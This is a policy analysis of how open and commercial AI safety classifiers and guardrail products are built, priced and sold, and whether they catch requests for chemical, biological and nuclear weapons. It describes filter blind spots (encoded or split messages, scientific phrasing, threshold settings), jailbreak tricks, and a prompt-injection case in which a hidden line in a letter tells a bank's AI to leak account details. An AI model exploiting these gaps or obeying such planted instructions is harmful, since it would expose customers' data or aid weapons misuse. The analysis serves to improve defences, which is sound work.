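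This is good evidence of spillover, since the same tool covers self-harm, video moderation and biology. OpenAI could then publish a version for outside deployers at modest extra cost.

The announcement's claim that gpt-oss-safeguard makes "this same approach available to anyone" is fair as a description of the approach, but the release consisted of two models and a short report. It didn't include the detailed taxonomy for biology or the fast classifiers that first identify biological content. OpenAI's public moderation service can't replace those classifiers because it has no category for biology. A deployer who wants to copy the biological safeguard would have to build both the taxonomy and the classifiers.

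### ROOST: money that isn't sales revenue

OpenAI prepared the release with Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that develops free safety software and launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founding partners include OpenAI, Google, the chat service Discord, the games company Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations (ROOST, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative*, 2025). ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, or about $7 million a year.

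None of this money comes from sales, because deployers get the tools free. The backers pay because they want the tools to exist. Discord and Roblox have many young users, so they have an interest in better moderation software. Discord's chief legal officer also chairs ROOST's board. Since the money doesn't depend on what deployers will buy, it could in principle fund protection against a harm that no deployer wants to pay to prevent.

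Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) describes ROOST as a fund for children's online safety, with tools to identify, review and report child sexual abuse material. That harm is very serious, but platforms encounter it regularly. ROOST's launch announcement doesn't mention CBRN weapons.

ROOST has since built tools to go with the classifiers. Osprey, its rules engine, can apply simple rules to everything on a platform and call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous cases. Coop is a console for human reviewers. ROOST also collects well-written policies, called "policy packs", that anyone can copy.

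Policy packs could matter a lot for catastrophic misuse, because one group of experts could write a biological weapons policy for thousands of deployers. The ready-made policies in the OpenAI guide, however, cover spam and teen safety. The teen pack's policy on "dangerous content" covers viral challenges, overdoses of allergy medicine, home piercings and removing moles with dental floss.

### Shieldstral's yes-or-no question

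Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and accepts text, images or both. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes it as a small classifier that fits on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, it is available under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Mistral built it for its own use, to screen the data it uses to train models further and to moderate the inputs and outputs of the models in Vibe, one of its products.

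Each request to Shieldstral has three parts. The instruction sets the context and how strict to be. The query is a single yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The document is the text or image to judge. Shieldstral doesn't write out any reasoning. Like ShieldGemma, it turns the likelihoods of "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1, with a default threshold of 0.5. The deployer can set a different threshold for each question, which is an advantage over gpt-oss-safeguard, which normally returns a label.

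The games forum could ask Shieldstral, "Does this post ask for a cheat or explain how to use one?" It would get a fast answer but no reasons. To catch people selling cheats as well, it could add a second query, since Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* recommends a separate query for each policy. A deployer that wants a single overall verdict can list several harms in the instruction and ask whether the content is unsafe.

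A small model that has to answer arbitrary questions needs unusual training data. Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million examples, according to its technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026): 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.5 million involving images, and 4.4 million synthetic text pairs.

The pairs train the model to tell similar harms apart. Mistral gives another language model a harmless text and two related categories, and has it rewrite the text to violate only one of them. In Mistral's example, the rewritten text encourages someone to burn down a house while the people inside are asleep. Mistral then trains the classifier to answer "yes" when asked whether this text encourages violence, and "no" when asked about the related category. The classifier has to use the question to get both answers right, because detecting that the text is alarming isn't enough to distinguish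 the two cases.

Mistral measured how much this helped on a validation set whose categories differed from those in training. Before safety training, the model flagged nothing. After training on public data alone, it had an F1 of 61.1% and a recall of 46%. Adding the synthetic pairs raised F1 to 84.4% and recall to 95%, but precision fell from about 91% to 76%. Mistral then blended the parameters of three versions of the model, which recovered the lost precision and raised F1 to 88.7%.

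### What Shieldstral's benchmarks test

Mistral tested Shieldstral, which runs on modest hardware, on 16 public benchmarks. Its average F1 on text was 84.9%, equal to that of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model nearly seven times its size. On images it scored 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for the runner-up. These are the developer's own results.

The text benchmarks cover toxic chat messages, hateful or violent content, harmful requests and unsafe answers, but none is devoted to CBRN weapons. Shieldstral's F1 on prompts was 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. Mistral warns that the model can also be less reliable on encoded or transliterated text. Someone looking for a weapon might disguise messages this way, which ordinary users rarely do.

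Mistral also built a test of how well classifiers adapt to new policies. It has 52 narrow categories, including bullying, piracy, voter suppression, pollution and poaching. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did best with an F1 of 94.1%, followed by Shieldstral with 91.3%. In the weapons of mass destruction category, gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 97% and Shieldstral about 94%.

The test behind those two scores is much easier than detecting catastrophic misuse. A language model rewrote a harmless text twice, once to be about weapons of mass destruction and once to be about conventional weapons. The classifier had to answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second. The scores show that the classifiers can tell a nerve agent from a rifle when the text makes the subject plain. They don't show whether the classifiers would catch a request that hides its purpose, or wrongly flag a virologist's harmless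 question.

ShieldGemma's result supports this reading. The model scored about 95% in the same category, slightly above Shieldstral, although Google's definitions for it never mention CBRN weapons. A general language model can evidently interpret the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", and doing well seems to require little more than that.

### Whether the classifier follows the policy

If a deployer bans hate speech and a classifier flags it, the classifier may be applying the written policy or just repeating what it learned in training. Ponak calls this an open evaluation question and reports that, in ROOST's own testing, Shieldstral does better with detailed policies than with terse ones.

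*LPG* (2026) separates the two by taking unsafe examples and removing only the rules they violated from the policy, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for applying policies, changed its verdict in only 36% and continued to flag the other examples, although no remaining rule forbade them.

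That experiment didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, and Mistral's training pairs target this failing. But other tests also find that written policies are hard to apply. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five configurable classifiers, and concluded that current systems "remain far from reliable", especially when rules depend on one another or use newly defined concepts. *AdaGuard* (2026) introduces a newer classifier that judges AI agents' behaviour under user-written policies. Its 4-billion-parameter version was right 89% of the time on one test and 72% on another.

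Some disobedience to the written policy might even help against catastrophic misuse, since a classifier that flags anthrax recipes under any policy is a safer default. It wouldn't help with harder cases, because a good biological policy needs many exceptions and technical terms to specify, for example, which alterations to which pathogens matter. SafePyramid found that both features make a policy difficult for classifiers to apply.

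### The cost of one more policy

Adding a policy on catastrophic misuse looks nearly free for a deployer that already runs a policy-conditioned classifier, because nobody has to train a model or buy a second product. With Shieldstral, a deployer that asks ten questions about every message could ask an eleventh for about 10% more computing. With gpt-oss-safeguard, it could add a few hundred tokens to the prompt. OpenAI has found that extra policies cause small but meaningful losses of accuracy, so the addition might slightly worsen the moderation of everyday harms. Still, the technical burden is low, and protection against blunt requests such as "how do I make sarin?" is mostly as inexpensive as it looks.

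However, a classifier that applies a written policy screens for weapons only if the deployer's policy covers them. Llama Guard 4 has a fixed taxonomy, so a company that installs it and changes nothing gets the category for indiscriminate weapons. If a games company instead installs gpt-oss-safeguard and writes a policy only about cheating, the correct verdict on a nerve gas recipe posted to its forum is "safe". Ponak reports that the vast majority of the open-weights safety models released to developers or added to ROOST's collection in 2026 let users supply the policy. This gives deployers welcome freedom, but it could also reduce the number that screen for weapons, since each deployer now has to think of doing so.

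Someone also has to write the policy. A forum's moderators know more about cheating in their game than OpenAI does, which is the best argument for letting them write the rules. But a bank or a tutoring company knows less about pathogens than OpenAI does. It doesn't know which questions about virus cultivation are routine, and would struggle to write four to six examples close to the line. Experts who could write them might reasonably hesitate to publish, because attackers could use a precise account of what a classifier flags to evade it. A shared policy pack could still cover the obvious cases, and a more detailed version could go to deployers under a confidentiality agreement. Either would need a funder, and neither the deployers nor ROOST's backers have said that this work is a priority.

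Even a well-written policy needs a model with knowledge of the subject. A rule against "methods that make a virus more transmissible" is of little use if the classifier can't recognise such a method when the message doesn't name its purpose. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without additional biological or cybersecurity data, and for that reason judged that its earlier study of the worst harm gpt-oss could do also applied to the new models. Leaving out that data was sensible, because anyone can download the weights, and a model that can recognise a dangerous protocol might help someone write one. But it means gpt-oss-safeguard has only the knowledge of biology that gpt-oss already had. Shieldstral is small, and its training examples came mostly from general safety datasets. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that Shieldstral did worse than other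 classifiers when asked whether content should be refused on biosecurity grounds.

A narrow biological detector may cost very little to build for someone with the right knowledge. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) introduces BioSafe-Guard, a language model trained on biomedical papers and then on just 600 requests, compared with Shieldstral's 54 million training examples. Half of the requests were for toxin designs and half for harmless protein designs, all drawn from a public protein database. Placed in front of 32 language models, BioSafe-Guard cut the paper's measure of harmful responses to 0.5% or less for every model. However, it covers only requests to design toxins, and the deployer can't extend it to viruses or nerve agents by editing a written policy.

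## Azure AI Content Safety: moderation sold by the volume of text

Deployers that don't want to run a classifier themselves can rent Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, a cloud service that checks text and images and returns a score for each kind of harm. Microsoft also markets it as Foundry Safety and as Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane. The service has no ready-made category for CBRN weapons. A request for help with such a weapon would fall under "violence", if the classifier flagged it at all.

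Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists the intended buyers: companies with AI chatbots, online marketplaces, games companies, messaging platforms, media companies and suppliers of school software. In Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, Zarfati (2023) argues that harmful material erodes users' trust in a platform, which can lead to financial losses.

### Four categories and a severity scale

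The service scores text in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Scores run from 0 to 7, and Microsoft groups them into four levels (safe, low, medium and high). One text can score in several categories. Microsoft trained and tested the text models in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others.

Zarfati gives an example text that begins in English with an instruction to twist a man's arm and ends in French with the man unconscious. It scored 4 (medium) for violence and 0 for every other category. The buyer in the example had set its violence threshold to low, so the text failed the check, but it would have passed with the threshold at high.

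The threshold names are easy to misread. A low threshold blocks the most content because it flags everything of low severity or higher. Microsoft's table labels the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive", which contradicts the table's own description of how they behave.

According to Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, the severity level indicates how severe it would be to display the content. That measure suits a forum or a game chat, where a slur or a threat does harm when someone reads it, but a laboratory protocol for a pathogen may harm nobody until someone follows it.

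### Where a weapons request would fall

Microsoft defines violence as language about physical actions intended to hurt or kill, and adds that the category "describes weapons, guns, and related entities". The definition lists weapons, bullying, terrorism and stalking as examples. For text, the severity levels work roughly as follows:

- Safe covers violent terms in education, history, medicine and science, as well as technical specifications of sporting guns.
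- Low covers violence in fiction without glorification, and personal experiences of violence.
- Medium covers graphic descriptions, bullying and threats. It also covers texts that seek or give instructions for a violent act that could cause "individual or mass harm".
- High covers terrorist propaganda, recruitment and the planning of attacks, including the bombing of civilian infrastructure.

None of these definitions mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The question "how do I release sarin in a station?" fits most naturally at medium, with bullying, one level below extremist propaganda. If a thriller publisher set its violence threshold to high so that its writers could describe murders, the filter would, by these definitions, allow the sarin question but still block an extremist recruitment leaflet. A message announcing a plan to attack a particular station might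 be rated high.

If a user asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium in larger quantities and doesn't mention hurting anyone, the request is most likely safe under Microsoft's definitions, because the terms appear in a scientific context. This rule makes sense for moderation, since a hospital couldn't use a classifier that flagged medical language, but it also gives someone who wants a weapon a reason to write like a scientist.

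The definitions show what Microsoft set out to detect, but the trained classifier could do better or worse than they suggest on real weapons requests. The image definitions are even less suited to catching weapons content, because they rate severity largely by gore, and a diagram of laboratory equipment contains none. Microsoft warns buyers in its overview that they cannot use the service to detect illegal images of child exploitation, but the overview has no similar warning about weapons of mass destruction.

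### What the added features protect

Microsoft has added several other checks, and each addresses a loss that a deployer would recognise.

| Feature | What it checks | The buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Offended users, complaints, a damaged brand |
| Prompt Shields | Jailbreaks in users' messages, and instructions hidden in documents or emails | An application that leaks data or breaks its owner's rules |
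| Groundedness detection | Whether an answer is supported by the source documents | Customers who act on false information |
| Protected material detection | Known lyrics, articles, recipes and public code in a model's output | Copyright claims |
| Blocklists | Exact words or phrases that the buyer chooses | Profanity, or terms specific to one business |
| Custom categories | Content that the buyer defines with examples | Harms that the standard categories miss |

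A seller can give buyers a strong reason to keep a filter on, as Microsoft does with copyright. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what its AI services produce. Microsoft says that customers may need to use the protected-code filter to qualify, so a company that turns it off could have to pay for its own defence.

Prompt Shields probably gives some protection against weapons misuse as a side effect, because a jailbreak meant to obtain a nerve gas recipe may use the same tricks as one meant to obtain insults. Companies have their own reasons to buy protection against prompt injection, which guardrail startups sell as a separate line of business. But Prompt Shields looks for attempts to get around an application's rules, so it isn't designed to catch a plain technical question about a pathogen.

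A blocklist is the quickest way for a buyer to add coverage of weapons. A list containing "sarin", "VX" and "anthrax" would also block a student's essay on the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, and would miss any request that described the substance without naming it.

### Building a CBRN category from examples

Custom categories are more promising, because they can recognise content that doesn't repeat a fixed phrase. In the standard version, Microsoft describes this procedure:

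1. The buyer names the category and defines it in at most 1,000 characters.
2. It uploads at least 50 examples of content that belongs in the category, and up to 5,000. Examples of content that doesn't belong are optional.
3. Microsoft's service uses a large language model to write further examples, then trains a new classifier on the enlarged set.
4. The buyer tests the classifier on texts that weren't in the training set.
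5. The buyer sends new messages to the classifier, which answers only yes or no.

Training takes about five to ten hours, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, which still calls the feature a preview. The feature works on English text, and each user can have up to three categories.

This procedure allows a buyer to make one of the three a CBRN category. A bank's security team could write 50 blunt requests for nerve agents and bombs in an afternoon, and the resulting classifier would probably catch other blunt requests. To catch disguised ones, an expert would have to write the examples. BioSafe-Guard was built from a model trained on biomedical papers, but Microsoft's customers can't choose the starting model.

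A weapons category would need many examples of harmless content, even though these may be optional. Without sample questions from vaccine researchers and toxicologists, the classifier could easily learn to flag all virology. Because it returns only yes or no, the buyer has no threshold to adjust, which makes such mistakes harder to fix. The main remedy is to change the examples and retrain.

The definition is also short, about half the length OpenAI suggests for a gpt-oss-safeguard policy. The service accepts only 1,000 characters of a message at a time, so a longer request has to go through in pieces, and each piece might look innocent alone. The language model that writes the extra examples might not produce realistic requests for a biological weapon, since many models would refuse.

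Microsoft also offers a rapid version for emerging incidents. The buyer supplies examples of the new content, and the service looks for texts with a similar meaning or for matching images. This could work well if instructions for making a toxin began to circulate on a platform, because the buyer could catch paraphrases of them. It is less useful against a method that nobody has posted before.

A weapons category would also take up one of the deployer's three category slots, which the company could otherwise use to detect something it sees every week, such as the sale of stolen accounts.

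### What a million messages cost

Microsoft charges for text by the record, with up to 1,000 characters in each. A 500-character message counts as one record, and a 7,500-character message counts as eight. The free tier covers 5,000 records a month.

*AI Content Safety*, a guide from Turbo360, which sells software for managing Azure costs, gives the standard price as $0.38 per 1,000 text records. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's customer forum quoted the same figure on August 25, 2025, in reply to *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?* (Dziaugys, 2025). The launch price in 2023 was $0.75, about twice as much.

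For a company that checks one million messages a month, each 2,000 characters long, every message uses two records:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \times 12 \times \frac{\$0.38}{1{,}000} = \$9{,}120 \text{ a year}$$

If the company also checks replies of the same length, the bill doubles to $18,240. Running Prompt Shields on the users' messages adds another $9,120. These are small sums for a business with a million messages a month, but they may exceed the cost of a cheap model's answers. Dziaugys, a customer, complained that content safety cost ten times as much as everything else combined.

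The advice on that thread suits everyday harms. One reply recommended checking either the user's message or the model's answer, and only sampling low-risk traffic. Sampling one message in ten will still quickly show a forum's operators whether they have a problem with hate speech, but if three users in a year ask for help with a biological weapon, it will most likely miss all three.

Turbo360 notes that all the text features share one rate. Under that pricing, Microsoft would earn nothing extra from an existing customer by adding a fifth score, for CBRN weapons, to the standard text check. It would have to pay the specialists who built and tested the category, and recover the cost by attracting or keeping customers. But buyers would pay nothing extra for the score, so they wouldn't need to value it much to leave it on. A thousand customers of the size in the example would bring in about $9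 million a year, which could pay for a small team of specialists if Microsoft chose to hire one.

Microsoft's product and pricing pages give no figures for the service's customers, volume or revenue. Microsoft offers a version that runs on the customer's own machines, for up to 720 million text records a year, 30 times the volume in the example. That much text would cost $273,600 at the standard rate, so Microsoft evidently expects some very large buyers.

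Other software companies also build the service into their products. According to UiPath's *May 2026* (2026), the company, which sells tools for automating office work, added a guardrail that uses Azure AI Content Safety to detect hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy* (2026) announces a similar addition to its software for connecting companies' systems, covering harmful content, jailbreaks, false answers and copyrighted material. Customers of both companies get Microsoft's categories, which don't include CBRN weapons.

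### The filter inside Azure's hosted models

Many companies use these classifiers without ordering them separately. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI and says that Content Safety powers the service's filter. The filter is on by default for every model in the service except Whisper, which transcribes speech. For other companies' text models that customers pay for by usage, Microsoft sets the default threshold to medium.

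With the stand-alone service, the buyer's own software decides which texts to send and what to do with the scores. The buyer can stop using a category whenever it likes. Customers have less freedom with the built-in filter on Azure OpenAI:

- All customers can move the thresholds for the four harm categories between low, medium and high.
- Only customers with Microsoft's approval can turn those categories off.
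- All customers can turn the jailbreak and protected-material filters off, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, although some must stay on to keep the copyright cover.

The approval rule gives Microsoft a control that Meta lacks, since anyone who downloads Llama Guard can delete its weapons category. But the rule gives less protection against weapons misuse than it appears to, because any customer can raise the violence threshold to high without approval, and Microsoft's definitions rate instructions for mass harm as medium. Any remaining protection would have to come from the hosted model's own refusals or from safeguards its developer built in, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

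### How Amazon and Google divide up harm

The other two big American cloud companies sell very similar products. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Guardrails as part of Bedrock, its service for hosted AI models. Google Cloud's Model Armor screens prompts and responses for models on Google's cloud or elsewhere. The comparison below draws on AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*.

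| | Azure AI Content Safety | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material |
| Closest to weapons | Violence, which lists weapons | Misconduct, which includes information about crime or harming people | Dangerous content, which promotes or gives access to harmful goods, services and activities |
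| CBRN category | None | None | None |
| What the levels measure | Severity | Confidence | Confidence |
| Jailbreak detection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AWS's violence category covers threats and glorification but doesn't mention weapons, so a request for a nerve agent fits better under misconduct, as does a question about shoplifting. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the buyer sets a filter strength for each category, and that a higher strength also blocks content the classifier is less sure about. A buyer might well want to block a possible nerve agent request on slight suspicion and a shoplifting question only when the classifier is confident, but the misconduct filter has a single strength setting for both.

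Bedrock's buyers can also write their own "denied topics". AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests that a bank could use guardrails to block illegal investment advice. Buyers could use the same feature to block content about biological weapons, probably with less work than Microsoft's custom categories require, though they would again have to define the topic.

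Google advises customers to start its general content filters, including the one for dangerous content, at high or medium confidence. It doesn't recommend the most sensitive setting for them because of the high risk of blocking harmless messages. This is good advice for most businesses, and it follows from the base-rate problem, but it means that the setting for the category closest to weapons is chosen to avoid annoying ordinary users. Google Cloud also says that Model Armor examines each prompt and response separately and doesn't decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters and digits. An attacker could therefore spread a request over several messages or encode it.

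Google applies Model Armor's check for references to child sexual abuse material by default, and customers can't turn it off. A cloud company can evidently impose a filter on every customer when it considers a harm serious enough. A compulsory weapons filter would be harder to sell, because its false alarms would affect paying customers such as chemistry departments and vaccine makers.

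## Guardrail startups: what businesses buy and what AI developers buy

Businesses that want more than a cloud company's content filter can buy a guardrail product from a specialist. Many of these specialists were startups, and from 2024 large security companies bought the best-known ones. The buyers mostly wanted protection against prompt injection and data leaks, and control of AI agents, which are models that take actions such as sending emails or changing files. A few other vendors, including Alice (formerly ActiveFence), test models on questions about CBRN weapons. That work is much closer to protection against catastrophic misuse, but fewer companies have a strong reason to pay for it.

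### What Lakera sold

AI specialists from Google and Meta founded Lakera in 2021. When it was sold in 2025, it had about 70 employees in Zurich and San Francisco, according to Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*. Its two main products were Lakera Red, which tests an AI application before launch, and Lakera Guard, which checks the application's traffic while people use it.

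The typical customer is a deployer that connects a chatbot or research assistant to its own sensitive data. This is how Lakera's chief executive, David Haber, described the market to Goldman (2024), in *Lakera snags $20 million*. The connection to company data creates most of the risk. Suppose a bank's employees use a chatbot that can read customers' records and draft replies to their letters. A fraudster sends in a letter with a line of tiny print, telling any AI that reads it to include another customer's account details in its answer. A guardrail product has several chances to stop this:

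1. It checks the employee's request, "draft a reply to this letter", and finds nothing wrong with it.
2. It checks the text of the letter before the model reads it, and may recognise the hidden line as an instruction.
3. If it misses the instruction, it checks the model's draft and may notice account details that shouldn't be there.
4. The bank's software then blocks the draft or alerts someone.

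A filter that looked only at the employee's message would miss the attack. Check Point, the Israeli security company that bought Lakera, says the product examines a model's inputs and outputs and the data that flows through it. That includes documents the application looks up for the model and data from the programs that connect it to outside tools. Check Point lists three things that Lakera's guardrails protect against:

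- prompt attacks, meaning attempts to manipulate the model
- data leakage
- content violations

Customers can also write rules about what a chatbot may discuss. Goldman gives the example of a company that doesn't want its chatbot to talk about competitors or reveal financial data. A customer could presumably write a rule against weapons questions too, and "content violations" may already cover some of them. Neither Check Point nor Haber mentioned weapons when describing the product's purpose.

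Lakera claimed a detection rate above 98% and a false-positive rate below 0.5%, with answers in under 50 milliseconds, according to CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera*. Independent tests are a better guide than a seller's own figures. Even if these figures are right, most flags would be false when attacks are rare. About one flag in six would be correct if one message in a thousand were an attack, but only about one flag in 5,000 if one message in a million were.

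### Gandalf and the supply of attacks

Lakera got much of its data on attacks from Gandalf, a free online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret password. The chatbot's defences get stronger with each level. Goldman reports that the game had millions of users, including Microsoft, which used it for security training. Lakera said in 2024 that its database was growing by tens of thousands of new attacks a day. By the time the company was sold in 2025, it had more than 80 million attack data points, according to Calcalist.

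The game makes training data cheaper to collect. Players invent attacks for fun, so Lakera doesn't have to pay people to do it. Lakera also has little need for experts to judge which attacks worked, because an attack succeeds if the chatbot reveals the password.

As with Microsoft's Prompt Shields, some of this knowledge should help against catastrophic misuse. The tricks players use to get the password, such as asking for it in a poem or claiming to be the game's programmer, might also get a model to describe a nerve agent.

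Gandalf's data contains very little about the weapons themselves, though, because the secret players try to extract is just a harmless word. A game about pathogens would meet the same obstacles as ShieldGemma's training method, because only experts could label the answers and a winning answer would itself be dangerous. Gandalf also produces few examples of plain technical questions that a model answers without any trickery, and such questions may be the easiest route for a competent attacker.

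### Who bought it, and why

Goldman names the file-storage company Dropbox and the bank Citi as Lakera customers, and says that a number of large technology and finance companies also used the product. In July 2024 Lakera announced a $20 million investment round, led by the European firm Atomico, that brought its total funding to $30 million. The venture funds of Dropbox and Citi both joined the round, so the two customers had a financial interest in Lakera. Still, a company that both uses a product and invests in its maker probably thinks the product solves a real problem.

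Matt Carbonara of Citi Ventures came closest to giving a customer's reasons for buying. He liked Lakera's focus on prompt injection, which he called "the first place people will be focused", and said that new kinds of attack need new countermeasures. This is an investor's view of demand, but it fits the losses a bank would expect. If a manipulated chatbot leaks account details, the bank has to tell its customers, deal with regulators and perhaps pay compensation. The bank has no comparable reason to worry that its chatbot will explain how to culture anthrax.

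### From $300 million to $190 million

Check Point announced the purchase in September 2025 without giving a price. Calcalist reported an estimated price of $300 million. Five months later, Check Point (2026) reported in its annual results that it had paid "approximately $190 million net cash consideration".

The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. A net cash price normally excludes the startup's own cash, any payment in shares, and later payments to staff who stay. These could explain some of the $110 million gap, or the estimate may have been too high. Even the lower figure is more than six times what investors had put into Lakera. It is about 7% of Check Point's annual revenue.

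Other security companies were making similar purchases. *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by the research firm Forrester, lists eight by eight different buyers over 18 months, including the purchases of Lakera, Protect AI, Robust Intelligence, CalypsoAI and Pangea. Two more of the buyers have since published what they paid. CrowdStrike gives the price of Pangea in its annual filing, and F5 gives the price of CalypsoAI in its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it had completed its purchase of Protect AI, but the announcement doesn't include a price.

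Check Point announced three more acquisitions in February 2026. One of them, Cyata, deals directly with AI agents. SecurityWeek, citing Calcalist, reports that the three cost about $150 million in total, including $85 million for Cyclops, which tracks a customer's computers and other assets. That leaves about $65 million for Cyata and the third company, Rotate.

| Startup | Buyer | Price | Disclosed or estimated | What the buyer wanted |
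|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera | Check Point | About $190 million, net cash | Disclosed by Check Point | Guardrails against prompt attacks, data leakage and content violations |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | $222.7 million, of which $212.1 million is net cash | Disclosed by CrowdStrike | Protection for prompts, data, models and agents |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $145.2 million in cash | Disclosed by F5 | Real-time defence, attack testing and data security |
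| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | Reported by Forrester | Scanning of models, attack testing, protection in operation and agent security |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500 million | Estimate, from Forrester | Checking AI models, as Forrester describes it |
| Cyata (2026) | Check Point | About $65 million together with Rotate | Derived from Calcalist's estimates | Finding AI agents and controlling what they do |

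The last column contains nothing specific to weapons. It mostly describes attacks on the customer's own systems.

The two largest prices deserve the most caution. For Lakera, Pangea and CalypsoAI, Forrester's figures add up to $740 million, while the buyers reported $558 million, about a quarter less. Such a gap can arise without a bad estimate. F5 itself announced CalypsoAI at $180 million "in purchase consideration" and then reported $145.2 million in its accounts, without explaining the difference. One possible reason is that a headline price may include share awards that employees earn by working for the buyer after the sale. CrowdStrike left that part of the awards out of the price it reported for Pangea in its filing.

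### What the accounts show

When a company buys another, its accountants divide the price among the things it acquired. They record the value of the existing software as "developed technology". CrowdStrike estimated the value of Pangea's software from the royalties it would otherwise have had to pay for such technology. Any part of the price that the accountants can't assign to a specific asset is goodwill.

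CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology at $13.2 million, or 6% of the purchase price, and recorded $209.9 million of goodwill. It attributed the goodwill mainly to Pangea's staff, planned growth in new markets and the benefits of combining the two businesses. F5 valued CalypsoAI's technology at $16.9 million, about 12% of the purchase price. These estimates involve a lot of judgment, and under accounting rules, the value of a skilled team counts as goodwill. Still, the figures suggest that both buyers paid much more for people and future sales than for existing software.

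The startups' existing sales can't explain the prices either. F5 told its shareholders that CalypsoAI's revenue and earnings were "not material" to its own operations. F5 has more than $3 billion in annual revenue, so an immaterial amount could still be several million dollars or more. CrowdStrike also said buying Pangea had no material effect on its accounts. The $558 million that the three buyers reported is therefore a bet on a market and doesn't measure what deployers were already spending on guardrails.

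According to Forrester, security companies bought AI security startups partly for reasons that had little to do with any particular threat. They wanted experts, early customers and a faster route to market, and above all they didn't want to be the only big vendor without an AI security product. Check Point looked at more than 20 startups before it chose Lakera, according to Calcalist. An acquirer with these motives needs a product that its salespeople can easily explain to a customer's head of security, such as one that stops a chatbot leaking data.

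A weapons detector would be much harder to sell to a head of security, who usually has a budget for protecting the company's own data and systems. Even customers with a professional interest in weapons seem to have bought ordinary security. CalypsoAI's investors included the venture fund of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and its customers included Palantir, a data company. But its lead investor, Paladin Capital Group, described the benefit to customers as innovating "without fear of data leaks and compliance failures". Leidos, which supplies technology to government, praised Protect AI for finding weaknesses in models, testing them automatically and protecting them in use. Leidos mentioned the "uniquely high" risks in national security work, but the measures it listed protect a customer's AI systems from attack. They don't protect the public from someone who gets dangerous information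 from a model through ordinary use.

### After the sale

Forrester expects the startups' features to become part of products that companies already use, such as firewalls and software that detects intruders. CrowdStrike (2025), for example, said it bought Pangea to add "AI Detection and Response" to Falcon, its main security platform, covering both the AI systems that companies build and the ones their employees use. The product was on general sale by the time CrowdStrike (2026) published its results for the year to January 2026. Adoption grew fivefold in one quarter, according to Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Extend ARR Scale and AI Security Focus*, but without the starting number it is unclear how many customers that represents.

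Bundling could help protect against catastrophic misuse. Check Point says it protects over 100,000 organisations, and more than 70,000 use Palo Alto Networks. If either company added a good CBRN classifier to its guardrails and switched it on by default, thousands of deployers might get protection they would never have ordered separately. Microsoft could have a similar effect by adding a CBRN score to its content filter.

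The startups bought in 2026, however, sell a different kind of protection. Check Point bought Cyata, whose role it describes as the discovery, governance and control of AI agents. This means finding out which agents a company's employees are running and limiting what those agents can access. CrowdStrike bought SGNL, which manages who and what can access a company's systems, and Seraphic Security, which protects web browsers. A company that has just let an agent into its email has good reason to buy such tools. They check whether the agent has permission to open a file or send a message, but that check does little to show whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.

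### Alice's questions about weapons

Alice's marketing does mention CBRN weapons. In June 2025 the company published a comparison of two widely used language models, described by Johnston (2025), in *What CBRN Testing Reveals About LLM Vulnerabilities*. Alice built its questions from four ingredients:

- **Five subjects:** biology, virology, chemistry, nuclear and radiology.
- **Ten activities:** development, production, acquisition, theft, transfer, stockpiling, weaponization, dissemination, concealment and handling.
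- **Three kinds of user:** someone with little knowledge of the subject, an expert, and a person who openly intends harm.
- **Three kinds of request:** to create harmful content, to retrieve dangerous information, or to describe how someone could carry out a harmful act.

Covering every combination just once would require writing 450 questions. The list of activities is broader than the weapons categories in most safety classifiers. For example, a question about moving stolen radioactive material past a border check involves hardly any science, so a classifier trained to detect laboratory methods could miss it.

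The user posing as a non-expert got an unsafe response more than 25% of the time. For the expert and the openly malicious user, the rate was above 45%. Nuclear and biological questions had the worst results among the subjects, and dissemination, concealment and transfer had the worst among the activities. Each test used a single message, but a real attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 76% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because a model that refuses one version of a question will often refuse the next.

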